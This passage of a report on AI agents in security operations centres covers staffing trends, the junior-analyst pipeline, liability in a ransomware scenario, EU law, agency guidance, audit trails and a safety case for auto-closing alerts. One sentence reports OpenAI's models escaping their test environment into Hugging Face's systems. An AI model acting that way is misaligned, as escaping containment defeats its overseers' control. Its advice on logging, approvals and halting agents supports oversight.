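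Abnormal AI, which sells email security, did nearly the opposite of replacing experienced analysts with junior staff. Patricia Titus, its field chief information security officer, said in Infosecurity Magazine's *AI SOCs Will Still Need SOC Analysts, Security Vendors Say* (2026) that her team no longer needed to hire five permanent tier-1 analysts after deploying the company's own AI. Existing staff moved up to tier-3 investigations, and university interns took over the remaining tier-1 work.

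The interns therefore replaced other junior staff, and experienced colleagues were nearby. Titus thinks it would be foolish to eliminate tier 1, because somebody has to do that work if the AI stops working. She also hopes to hire the interns when they graduate. This is a sensible arrangement, though her account comes from a vendor and includes no figures on missed attacks.

There seems to be no documented case of a centre replacing its experienced analysts with junior staff and a language model, so there are no security outcomes to examine. The closest evidence is a SANS Institute statement, based on a survey of almost 1,000 people, that skills gaps are producing "real, measurable security failures". The statement covers skills gaps of every kind, and SANS sells training to close them.

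Surveys suggest that AI-related cuts are common and affect juniors at least as much as seniors:

- The security vendor Barracuda found that 56% of organisations had cut staff because of AI, with the cuts split evenly between entry-level and higher roles (Help Net Security's *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (2026)).
- Among the survey's 200 Australian respondents, 45% reported entry-level cuts and 33% senior ones, according to Information Age's *AI is killing off entry-level cybersecurity jobs*.
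- In a SANS survey of more than 900 leaders and human resources staff, 39% reported no AI-related reductions. Entry-level analysts were the most affected group, at 32%, as SC Media's *AI-related job cuts mostly hit entry-level roles, as AI skills become essential* (2026) reports.

If juniors with models were replacing seniors, the cuts should fall mainly on seniors. Some of these cuts may also have little to do with AI's abilities, because a company can cut staff to fund AI long before the AI can do their work. Jeff Combs, a recruitment consultant, told Infosecurity Magazine that many laid-off security workers said their companies were cutting payroll to pay for AI investments. The Deepwatch statement can be read the same way.

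Security leaders' stated intentions are a poor guide to whether they will cut staff. In a 2025 survey by Abnormal AI, 96% of security leaders had no intention of cutting staff because of AI (BetaNews, *AI moves from optional to essential in cybersecurity, according to new findings*). Yet in a survey by the vendor Exabeam the same year, 37% of respondents said they had already let security staff go because automation had reduced the need for them, and 18% had hired specialists (ITPro, *Executives think AI can supercharge cybersecurity teams*).

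Other employers are redeploying juniors or hiring more of them. In Strike48's survey of 534 leaders, 42% were retraining tier-1 analysts to supervise agents, 38% were moving them into investigation and 30% were adding entry-level analysts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*.

### Job adverts

Hiring data also count against the idea that juniors are displacing experienced staff. Cisco's report compares job adverts for cybersecurity roles in the G7 countries with those of a year earlier. Between October 2025 and March 2026, adverts with a senior title rose 65.0% and those with a junior title rose 5.9%. In the previous six months, senior adverts rose 46.1% and junior ones fell 0.6%.

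The gap between the 65% rise in senior adverts and the 5.9% rise in junior ones is also weak evidence that junior jobs are disappearing, though commentators often cite it for that. Only 6.7% of the adverts had a senior title and 0.7% a junior one. Cybersecurity adverts as a whole rose 9.5%, so the 92.6% with neither title must have risen by roughly 5% to 7%. Junior adverts therefore grew about as fast as most others, and only senior adverts grew much faster.

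Some of the growth in senior adverts may come from employers adding "senior" to the titles of unchanged jobs. Adverts also measure hiring plans, not hires or layoffs. SOC analyst jobs made up 12% of the adverts, so the trend for analysts could differ from the overall one. At most, the data show that employers in this field increasingly ask for experience.

Security workers are more pessimistic about junior jobs. In a July 2026 survey by the professional body ISC2, also reported in Infosecurity Magazine, 56% said AI had reduced the need for entry-level positions over the past year.

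### What people in the field expect

Much of the apparent conflict between forecasts of job losses comes from their different time frames. In a survey of 1,200 IT security professionals, 80% thought AI would significantly reduce the number of people needed for their current roles, and 46% of those (about 37% of the whole sample) expected this within two years (CyberEdge Group's *Four in Five IT Security Pros Believe AI May Cost Them Their Jobs* (2026)). IT-Online's *As AI adoption grows, more security alerts are ignored* (2026) reports that 57% of respondents to Prophet Security's survey expected AI to reshape SOC work without cutting headcount over the next two years. Both results could be true of the same workforce.

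Among Swimlane's respondents, 47% thought SOC careers would become harder to get into, according to TechCentral.ie, and just 1% expected the analyst career path to stay as it is, according to Help Net Security. The most common prediction was that there would be new jobs overseeing and coordinating AI. Only a small share thought traditional roles would simply shrink.

The Reddit posters in Nath and colleagues' study widely expected models to take over tier-1 work, and expected people to keep incident response and threat hunting. One avoided the tools altogether, not wanting to "contribute to my own obsolescence". Nath and colleagues couldn't verify who the posters were, and people who discuss AI on Reddit probably know more about it than most analysts do.

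Executives trust AI more than analysts do. ITPro reports that in Exabeam's survey, 38% of executives were willing to let AI complete tasks independently, compared with 10% of analysts. Analysts see more of the errors, but they also have more to lose if the AI works, so neither group is neutral.

### Fewer juniors now, fewer seniors later

A centre that stops hiring juniors may run short of experienced analysts later, even if it keeps all the ones it has now. CrowdStrike's president, Michael Sentonas, asked in Computer Weekly where tier-3 and tier-4 analysts would come from if nobody started at tier 1. Sentonas also said the technology has not reached the point where fewer people are needed. CrowdStrike had cut about 500 jobs, 5% of its staff, in May 2025, though not necessarily in security operations.

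The delay makes the problem easy to ignore. Suppose an industry has 100 senior analysts and 10% leave each year. Juniors take five years to become senior, and half leave the field before then. The industry must hire 20 juniors a year to replace the 10 seniors who leave.

If a security operations centre halves its hiring of juniors to 10 a year, the number of seniors stays the same for five years, because the juniors it hired earlier are still moving up. After that, only five people a year reach senior level, and the number of seniors falls to about 80 within another five years and eventually to 50. If the centre starts hiring more juniors only when it notices the shortage, promotions will not recover for another five years.

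Cutting junior posts can be rational for each centre even if it leaves all of them short of experienced staff. A centre that trains a junior for five years pays the full cost and may then lose that person to a rival that trained nobody, so no single employer has much reason to prevent the shortage.

The research firm Gartner forecasts that by 2028 a third of senior security operations roles will stay vacant for more than a year. Its analysts D'Hoinne and Shoard explain in *Security Skills Gap to Leave One-Third of Senior Roles Vacant by 2028* that automation reduces entry-level jobs, which deprives juniors of the experience they need to advance. They also expect deskilling to worsen the high turnover among senior staff. They recommend faster promotion, better retention and regular manual checking as part of training.

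The forecast of a severe shortage of senior analysts by 2028 looks early if the cause is cuts to junior roles. If juniors need five years to become senior, cuts made in 2025 would start to reduce the supply around 2030. A severe shortage by 2028 would have to come mostly from turnover, rising demand or career paths shorter than five years.

The shortage isn't inevitable. If AI removes the dullest work and all 10 juniors stay instead of half, 10 people a year still reach senior level. Faster learning would help too, and vendors such as Dropzone AI say centres can already promote juniors sooner. But promotion alone doesn't give people the judgement they used to learn from routine alerts. Demand for seniors could also fall if agents learn to handle the hardest cases. An employer that stops hiring juniors today is relying on this happening within about five years.

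Nath and colleagues describe the problem as a circular dependency, because supervising a model takes experienced analysts and the model does the work that used to give analysts their experience. Cisco's report suggests having juniors do basic tasks by hand in dedicated rotations and then audit the agents' work. That could preserve the path to senior jobs, but it costs money, which the argument for replacing experienced analysts with juniors and models omits.

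### An experiment that would settle it

A good trial would give juniors and experienced analysts the same current agent and the same cases, in the same weeks. Independent researchers would need to run it, because most existing evidence comes from vendors. Two more groups, one of juniors and one of experienced analysts, would work without the agent to show how much it helps each. The researchers should also test the agent alone. If juniors with the agent catch no more attacks than the agent does by itself, they are not providing any oversight.

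The cases should test each premise of the argument:

- On some attacks, the agent gives a wrong "harmless" verdict with a plausible explanation, as in Bono's trial.
- Some harmless cases, such as an unusual backup, make sense only to someone who knows the organisation. Including experienced analysts who are new to the centre would separate experience from local knowledge.
- In others, participants get raw evidence with no questions, so they have to work out what to investigate.
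- Participants can call an outside expert, at a realistic price and with a realistic delay. The researchers count the unnecessary calls and the hard cases that nobody passed on.

The trial must be large enough to show that juniors are nearly as good, which is harder than failing to find a difference. Suppose experienced analysts with the agent catch 90% of attacks, and an employer would accept juniors who catch at least 85%. If juniors are in fact just as good, the trial needs about 450 attack cases per group for an 80% chance of showing that they meet this standard. At ten attacks per person, each group needs about 45 people, or more if some analysts are consistently better than others.

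A managed provider could then test the result in real work. It would randomly assign consenting customers to junior or mixed teams for a year and stage the same attacks against both groups. Experienced analysts would recheck the juniors' decisions in the background and step in if the juniors missed a real attack. The provider should count those interventions as misses, because a centre without experienced analysts would have nobody to step in.

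A one-year trial can't show whether the juniors would become good senior analysts. For that, the researchers would have to follow them for about five years, test them regularly without the agent, and compare them with juniors who had trained in mixed teams.

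## Who is accountable, and what assurance should a deployment have?

Suppose a managed provider monitors the systems of a food manufacturer in the EU. At 22:40 on a Friday, a contractor's account logs in to a server it has never used, and a detection rule raises an alert. The provider's agent searches for other activity by the same account but enters the user name in the wrong format, finds nothing and dismisses the alert. At 04:00 on Sunday, ransomware encrypts the ordering system. The factory stops for four days, at a cost of $2 million.

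Four companies had a part in that dismissal. The manufacturer bought the monitoring, the provider ran it, a software vendor supplied the agent, and a model developer supplied the language model inside it.

The usual answer is that a human remains accountable. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) places accountability for outcomes with "the human cyber defender". According to Khaleej Times' *As AI agent use grows in the UAE* (2026), the security company HelpAG has put more than 20 agents into its SOC and has other agents supervise them, but leaves final accountability with a human. In the ransomware case, no human saw the alert, so blaming the analyst on shift would achieve little. The person who decided that the agent could close this type of alert without review is the one who can answer for the dismissal. The provider and the manufacturer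 should each name that person before the agent goes live.

### Who pays

The manufacturer's contract is with the provider, so its first claim is against the provider. Monitoring contracts usually promise reasonable care and don't guarantee that the provider will catch every attack. Even an agent that works as expected misses some attacks, so one miss doesn't prove that the provider broke the contract. The manufacturer has a stronger case if the provider never measured the miss rate, or knew about the user name problem and didn't fix it.

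The manufacturer also has to show that escalating the alert would have prevented the loss. If an analyst had an 80% chance of recognising the attack and then a 70% chance of containing it in time, the overall chance of preventing the loss was 56%, and the provider will argue that there was a 44% chance of the loss happening even if the alert had been escalated.

Contracts also commonly cap damages, often at around a year's fees. If the provider charges $120,000 a year, a customer that won its whole claim would recover 6% of the loss. The provider can try to recover its payment from the software vendor, and the vendor from the model developer, but each contract is likely to have its own cap. Model developers' standard terms generally disclaim any promise that the output is accurate, so the developer will probably pay nothing.

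Suppose the manufacturer also has cyber insurance that pays up to $1 million. It still bears $880,000 of the loss if it keeps the provider's $120,000, or $1 million if the insurer claims that money. The insurer may contest the policy if the manufacturer described its security inaccurately. In 2022, the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a policy because the customer had allegedly misstated its use of multifactor authentication, and the two sides agreed to void it. A company that told its insurer that analysts review every alert should update that statement before an agent starts closing alerts. The provider should check its liability policy, because some insurers now exclude losses caused by AI.

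EU liability law doesn't fill much of the gap. New product liability rules cover software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Only individuals can claim under them, so the manufacturer can't use them to recover its lost production. The European Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

The contract therefore has to do most of the work. The manufacturer could ask for:

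- a list of the alert types that the agent may close without review, which the provider can't extend without written consent
- a higher damages cap for attacks that the agent dismissed without review
- the complete record of any decision within 24 hours of a request
- notice before the provider changes the model or the agent's instructions
- the right to have the agent switched off

### Binding law in the EU

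The NIS2 directive binds companies through each member state's national law. It covers mostly medium and large organisations in listed sectors, including food production, as well as managed security providers. The manufacturer and the provider must therefore manage their cyber risks, including those from suppliers. Their management must approve and oversee the measures they take, and can be held liable for failures.

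The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied directly to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. If the customer were a bank, it would remain fully responsible for meeting DORA's requirements however much of the work it outsourced. Its contract would have to cover where the provider processes data and how the provider helps during incidents. For critical or important functions, the contract would also need to include audit rights and an exit plan.

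Both laws set deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the authorities.

| Report | NIS2 | DORA |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | 4 hours after classifying the incident as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| Fuller report | 72 hours after becoming aware | 72 hours after the first report |
| Final report | One month after the fuller report | One month after the latest fuller report |

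If the manufacturer discovers the ransomware at 06:00 on Sunday, its first warning is due by 06:00 on Monday. A contract that gives the provider two days to tell customers about an incident would allow the provider to notify the manufacturer after that deadline.

Using an agent makes it less clear when an organisation becomes aware of an incident. EU data protection authorities consider an organisation aware of a data breach once it is reasonably certain that one has occurred. By that standard, the dismissed alert on Friday wouldn't have started the notification period. But if the agent had correctly identified the attack on Friday and nobody had read its escalation until Monday, a regulator could reasonably argue that the company knew on Friday. Neither NIS2 nor DORA mentions SOC agents or settles whether an agent's finding counts as the organisation's own knowledge.

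Most of the EU AI Act's obligations apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in critical infrastructure such as electricity and water supply. Its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) exclude components used solely for cybersecurity, so an ordinary triage agent is probably not high-risk, even at a power company. An agent that looks for disloyal employees is harder to classify, because the Act also treats some systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties, such as giving technical documentation to companies that build on their models, but these duties don't determine who pays for the damage from a missed attack.

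### Guidance from cyber agencies

National cyber agencies have given more specific but non-binding advice. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Cyber Security Centre, 2026), advises organisations to define who is legally accountable for an agent and who owns the risk. It also says that people should decide in advance which actions need approval, and that the agent should stop and escalate when it is uncertain.

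The agencies also recommend using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this would rule out most SOC agents, which read sensitive telemetry and can let an attack continue with one mistake. But none of the scenarios in the guidance involves a SOC; they involve procurement, customer support, software updates and payments.

*Opportunities for AI in Cyber Defence* does address SOCs. Australia published it in May, and the British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies joined as co-authors in August (NCSC-NZ, 2026). In its triage scenario, an AI platform suppresses false positives and passes the most important incidents to analysts. The organisation gains confidence in the platform over time, but the scenario doesn't explain how anyone would notice an attack among the suppressed alerts. The guidance would limit autonomous actions to narrowly scoped, preapproved and reversible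 ones. Closing an alert can meet all three conditions on paper, since anyone can reopen it, but people rarely reopen closed alerts.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the same difficulty establishing which actions are "low-risk". Dave Chismon, one of its technology chiefs, argues in *One does not simply defend agentically* that defenders can't use AI in the way attackers can. ITPro's *NCSC talks up agents for cyber defense* reports that the NCSC wants organisations to automate the lowest-risk actions first, which are often those that advise a person rather than change a system. Chismon also calls for more research on how to prove that such actions are low-risk. Closing alerts would be a good subject for that research.

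In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and got into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. It still expects agents to be a major help to defenders, but recommends approval points for riskier actions, auditable logs, and a way to halt the agent.

The US standards body NIST is further behind. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), lists sifting alerts as a use of AI in cyber defence, along with teams of agents that act against attacks and check each other. It leaves each organisation to judge whether such tools are mature enough. NIST planned to publish a fuller draft in 2026 but was still reviewing comments in mid-November, according to its *Cyber SI Profile* page. The new name follows an order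 of 29 September that told US agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but covers the same technologies as before, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. NIST is also working on more detailed security controls for single agents and groups of agents.

Voluntary guidance can still matter in a dispute, because a provider that ignored all of this advice would probably find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care. KPMG (2026) thinks regulators may come to use the NIST profile as a benchmark for diligence.

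### Reconstructing the decision

On Sunday morning, the manufacturer will want to know why the agent dismissed the alert. A usable audit trail needs much more than the sentence "no other suspicious activity found", because nobody can tell from that alone why the agent dismissed it.

| What to record | What it would show in the ransomware case |
|---|---|
| The alert, the events behind it and the version of the detection rule | What the agent had to start from |
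| The agent's instructions and background material, as they stood that night | Whether past false alarms led it to expect another |
| The exact text of each search, with the logs and period it covered | Whether the user name was right |
| The results, with empty, failed and cut-off searches marked as such | Whether there was nothing to find or the search didn't work |
| The model's exact version and settings, and any switch to another model | Which model made the decision |
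| The verdict, the stated confidence and the evidence cited | What the dismissal rested on |
| Any approval, and what the approver had on screen | Whether a person could have spotted the mistake |
| Actions taken, with times and outcomes | Whether anything was contained |

With these records, an investigator could find the wrong user name in minutes, repeat the search with the right one and see what the agent should have found. The centre must also keep the underlying telemetry, because the search can't be repeated without it.

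Ordinary software should write the record, because a model's account of its reasoning may leave out what drove the decision. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend giving agents no write access to logs and requiring a person to approve any request to delete audit records. They also warn that splitting a task among several agents can fragment the logs and obscure which one made a mistake. Putting a single case number on every search, message and action would help link these records.

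Text is cheap to store, though the agencies worry about the size of these logs. The simple strategies in ALERT-BENCH used about 5,000 to 33,000 tokens per alert. At roughly four characters per token, 10,000 alerts a day would produce 0.2 to 1.3 gigabytes daily, or less than 500 gigabytes a year. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep their logs for at least six months. A year would be safer for a SOC, since espionage can go unnoticed for months.

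The investigators should also rerun the decision many times. If the agent dismisses the alert in 95 of 100 reruns, the fault is systematic, and the provider should search its other customers' cases for it. If it dismisses the alert in only three, the original dismissal was closer to chance. But this test works only while the same model is available.

### Outages and withdrawn models

A supplier that promises 99.5% availability can be offline for 3.6 hours in a 30-day month and still meet that target. The example centre receives about 1,670 alerts in four hours. In that time, five analysts who spend 15 minutes on each alert could read 80 of them, or about 5%. An outage is a bigger problem for a managed provider, because it stops the agent for all of its customers at once and they all depend on the same analysts. Other providers that use the same model will be short of staff at the same time.

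A second model from another supplier can take over only if the centre has already tested it in the same agent, because an agent's accuracy can vary as widely between models as AIDA's did. Alerts should stay open if no tested model is available, a model refuses a request or a search times out.

Developers also retire old models, usually with some notice, and may change a model without changing its name. Either can make the agent's test results obsolete. The centre should ask for a fixed version and enough notice to repeat its tests, which may take several weeks if they include silent parallel running. The Australian Cyber Security Centre suggests asking vendors which outside models they depend on, what happens when the AI fails, and how much a customer could take to another vendor. The last question matters because detection rules and workflows may work only in one vendor's product.

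### Telemetry outside the organisation

An agent that uses a model in the cloud sends out some of the organisation's most sensitive data. Logs contain employees' names and movements, the layout of the network and sometimes working passwords or access tokens. To investigate a phishing report, the agent may send the whole email. In the ransomware case, the contractor's records could pass from the manufacturer to the provider, the vendor, the model developer and a cloud host, perhaps in several countries.

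Most of the 25 practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues had used public cloud services like ChatGPT, and data leakage was one of the five risks the researchers asked them to rate. Under EU data protection law, the manufacturer generally remains responsible for personal data in its telemetry and must authorise the subcontractors that process it. The manufacturer should find out which companies receive the data, where they process it, how long they keep it and whether anyone trains models on it. The answers should go into the contract, since a vendor's default settings can change.

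The provider can also send less data to the model. Software can first remove passwords and tokens from the logs and replace names with consistent labels that only the provider can translate back. For the most sensitive customers, the provider could run a model on its own machines. Aleksandar Valjarevic, HelpAG's chief executive, says that companies can't use public or frontier models for everything. A self-hosted model may be less accurate, so the provider would have to measure its accuracy. Self-hosting also doesn't protect the audit trail, which contains copies of the same data and needs equally strict access controls.

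### The manual fallback

Analysts can't do the agent's whole job by hand, so the fallback plan has to specify in advance what they will skip. The example centre's written plan might put alerts about administrators, backup systems and servers at the top of the queue. Ordinary scripts could group identical alerts, and older playbooks could look up addresses and staff records. Everything else would wait, marked as unread, until the agent was working again.

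Even this may be too slow against attackers' agents, which CISA has encountered in numerous incidents, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). Florian Roth of the security company Nextron Systems points out that deciding to take a production system offline can still take an hour. A fallback therefore needs some containment that works without a language model, such as a fixed rule that isolates a workstation when it starts encrypting files. The owners of important servers should agree in advance who may disconnect them. Roth recommends removing services and access that nobody needs, which would also leave analysts less to defend during an outage.

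CISA advises organisations to practise their response plans, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre wants them to test what happens when AI tools fail, are compromised or produce unreliable output. These call for different exercises:

- For a failure, the manager cuts the agent's connection to the model for four hours without warning the analysts, and includes a few staged attacks. The manager measures how long they take to notice the outage, how many of the attacks they find and how quickly they contain them. The first exercise should take place on a weekday with extra staff standing by, and a later one at night.
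- For a compromise, the team practises revoking the agent's credentials and reviewing everything it did in the past week.
- For unreliable output, the manager gives the agent a faulty search tool in a copy of the system and sees whether anyone notices. This is probably the hardest exercise, because the agent keeps closing alerts and the queue looks healthy.

### A safety case for one alert type

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for one stated use. Regulators of nuclear plants and railways have long required them. No one seems to have published one for a SOC agent, but a centre could write one for an agent that closes impossible-travel alerts.

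The claim is that, for impossible-travel alerts on ordinary employees' accounts, the agent closes no more than 5% of the alerts caused by real attacks. Suppose the centre gets 200 such alerts a day, of which one in 1,000 is an attack, and the agent closes 180. That saves 45 hours of analysts' time a day, worth about $985,000 a year at $60 an hour. Of the 73 attack alerts a year, the agent would close at most about four. The resulting losses would be up to about $73,000 a year if each missed attack cost $20,000, but up to about $3.7 million, far more than the saving, if each cost $1 million. The claim therefore has to exclude administrators, finance staff and anyone else whose account could be used to do that much damage.

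**The evidence.** The centre needs to show that:

- ordinary code lets the agent close an alert only when it has found a positive innocent reason, such as a matching session on the company VPN, in records that the intruder couldn't have written
- the agent escalated all of 60 varied staged attacks, which supports the 5% limit with 95% confidence (if it closed one, the centre would need 93 attacks with no other miss)
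- some of those attacks included cover stories, and some used a stolen VPN login
- analysts who hadn't seen the verdicts agreed with a sample of the closures
- someone outside the team could reconstruct 20 closures from the audit trail alone
- the analysts have rehearsed working without the agent

The most serious objection to this safety case is that an intruder who connects to the company's VPN with a stolen login creates exactly the record that the agent accepts as innocent. If the agent closes those alerts, the centre should require more evidence, such as a login from a company laptop that the employee has used before, and run the tests again.

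Automatic closing should stop if the agent closes an alert about a real attack, if the audit trail has gaps, or if the number of closures suddenly doubles. It should also stop until the agent passes the tests again whenever the model, the agent's instructions, the detection rule or the VPN changes.

Monthly staged attacks need a more lenient rule. Suppose the centre stages 20 attacks a month and the agent's true recall is 98%. Suspending the agent after any miss would take this good agent out of service about one month in three. Suspending it only after two misses in a month would reduce that to 6% of months. If the agent's recall fell to 80%, the two-miss rule would still suspend it in 93% of months. A single miss should lead to an investigation.

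The provider should write the assurance case because it has the evidence, and the accountable person at the manufacturer should sign it because the manufacturer bears most of the loss. The signature should expire after six months, so that the agent can keep closing alerts only if someone reviews the evidence again.
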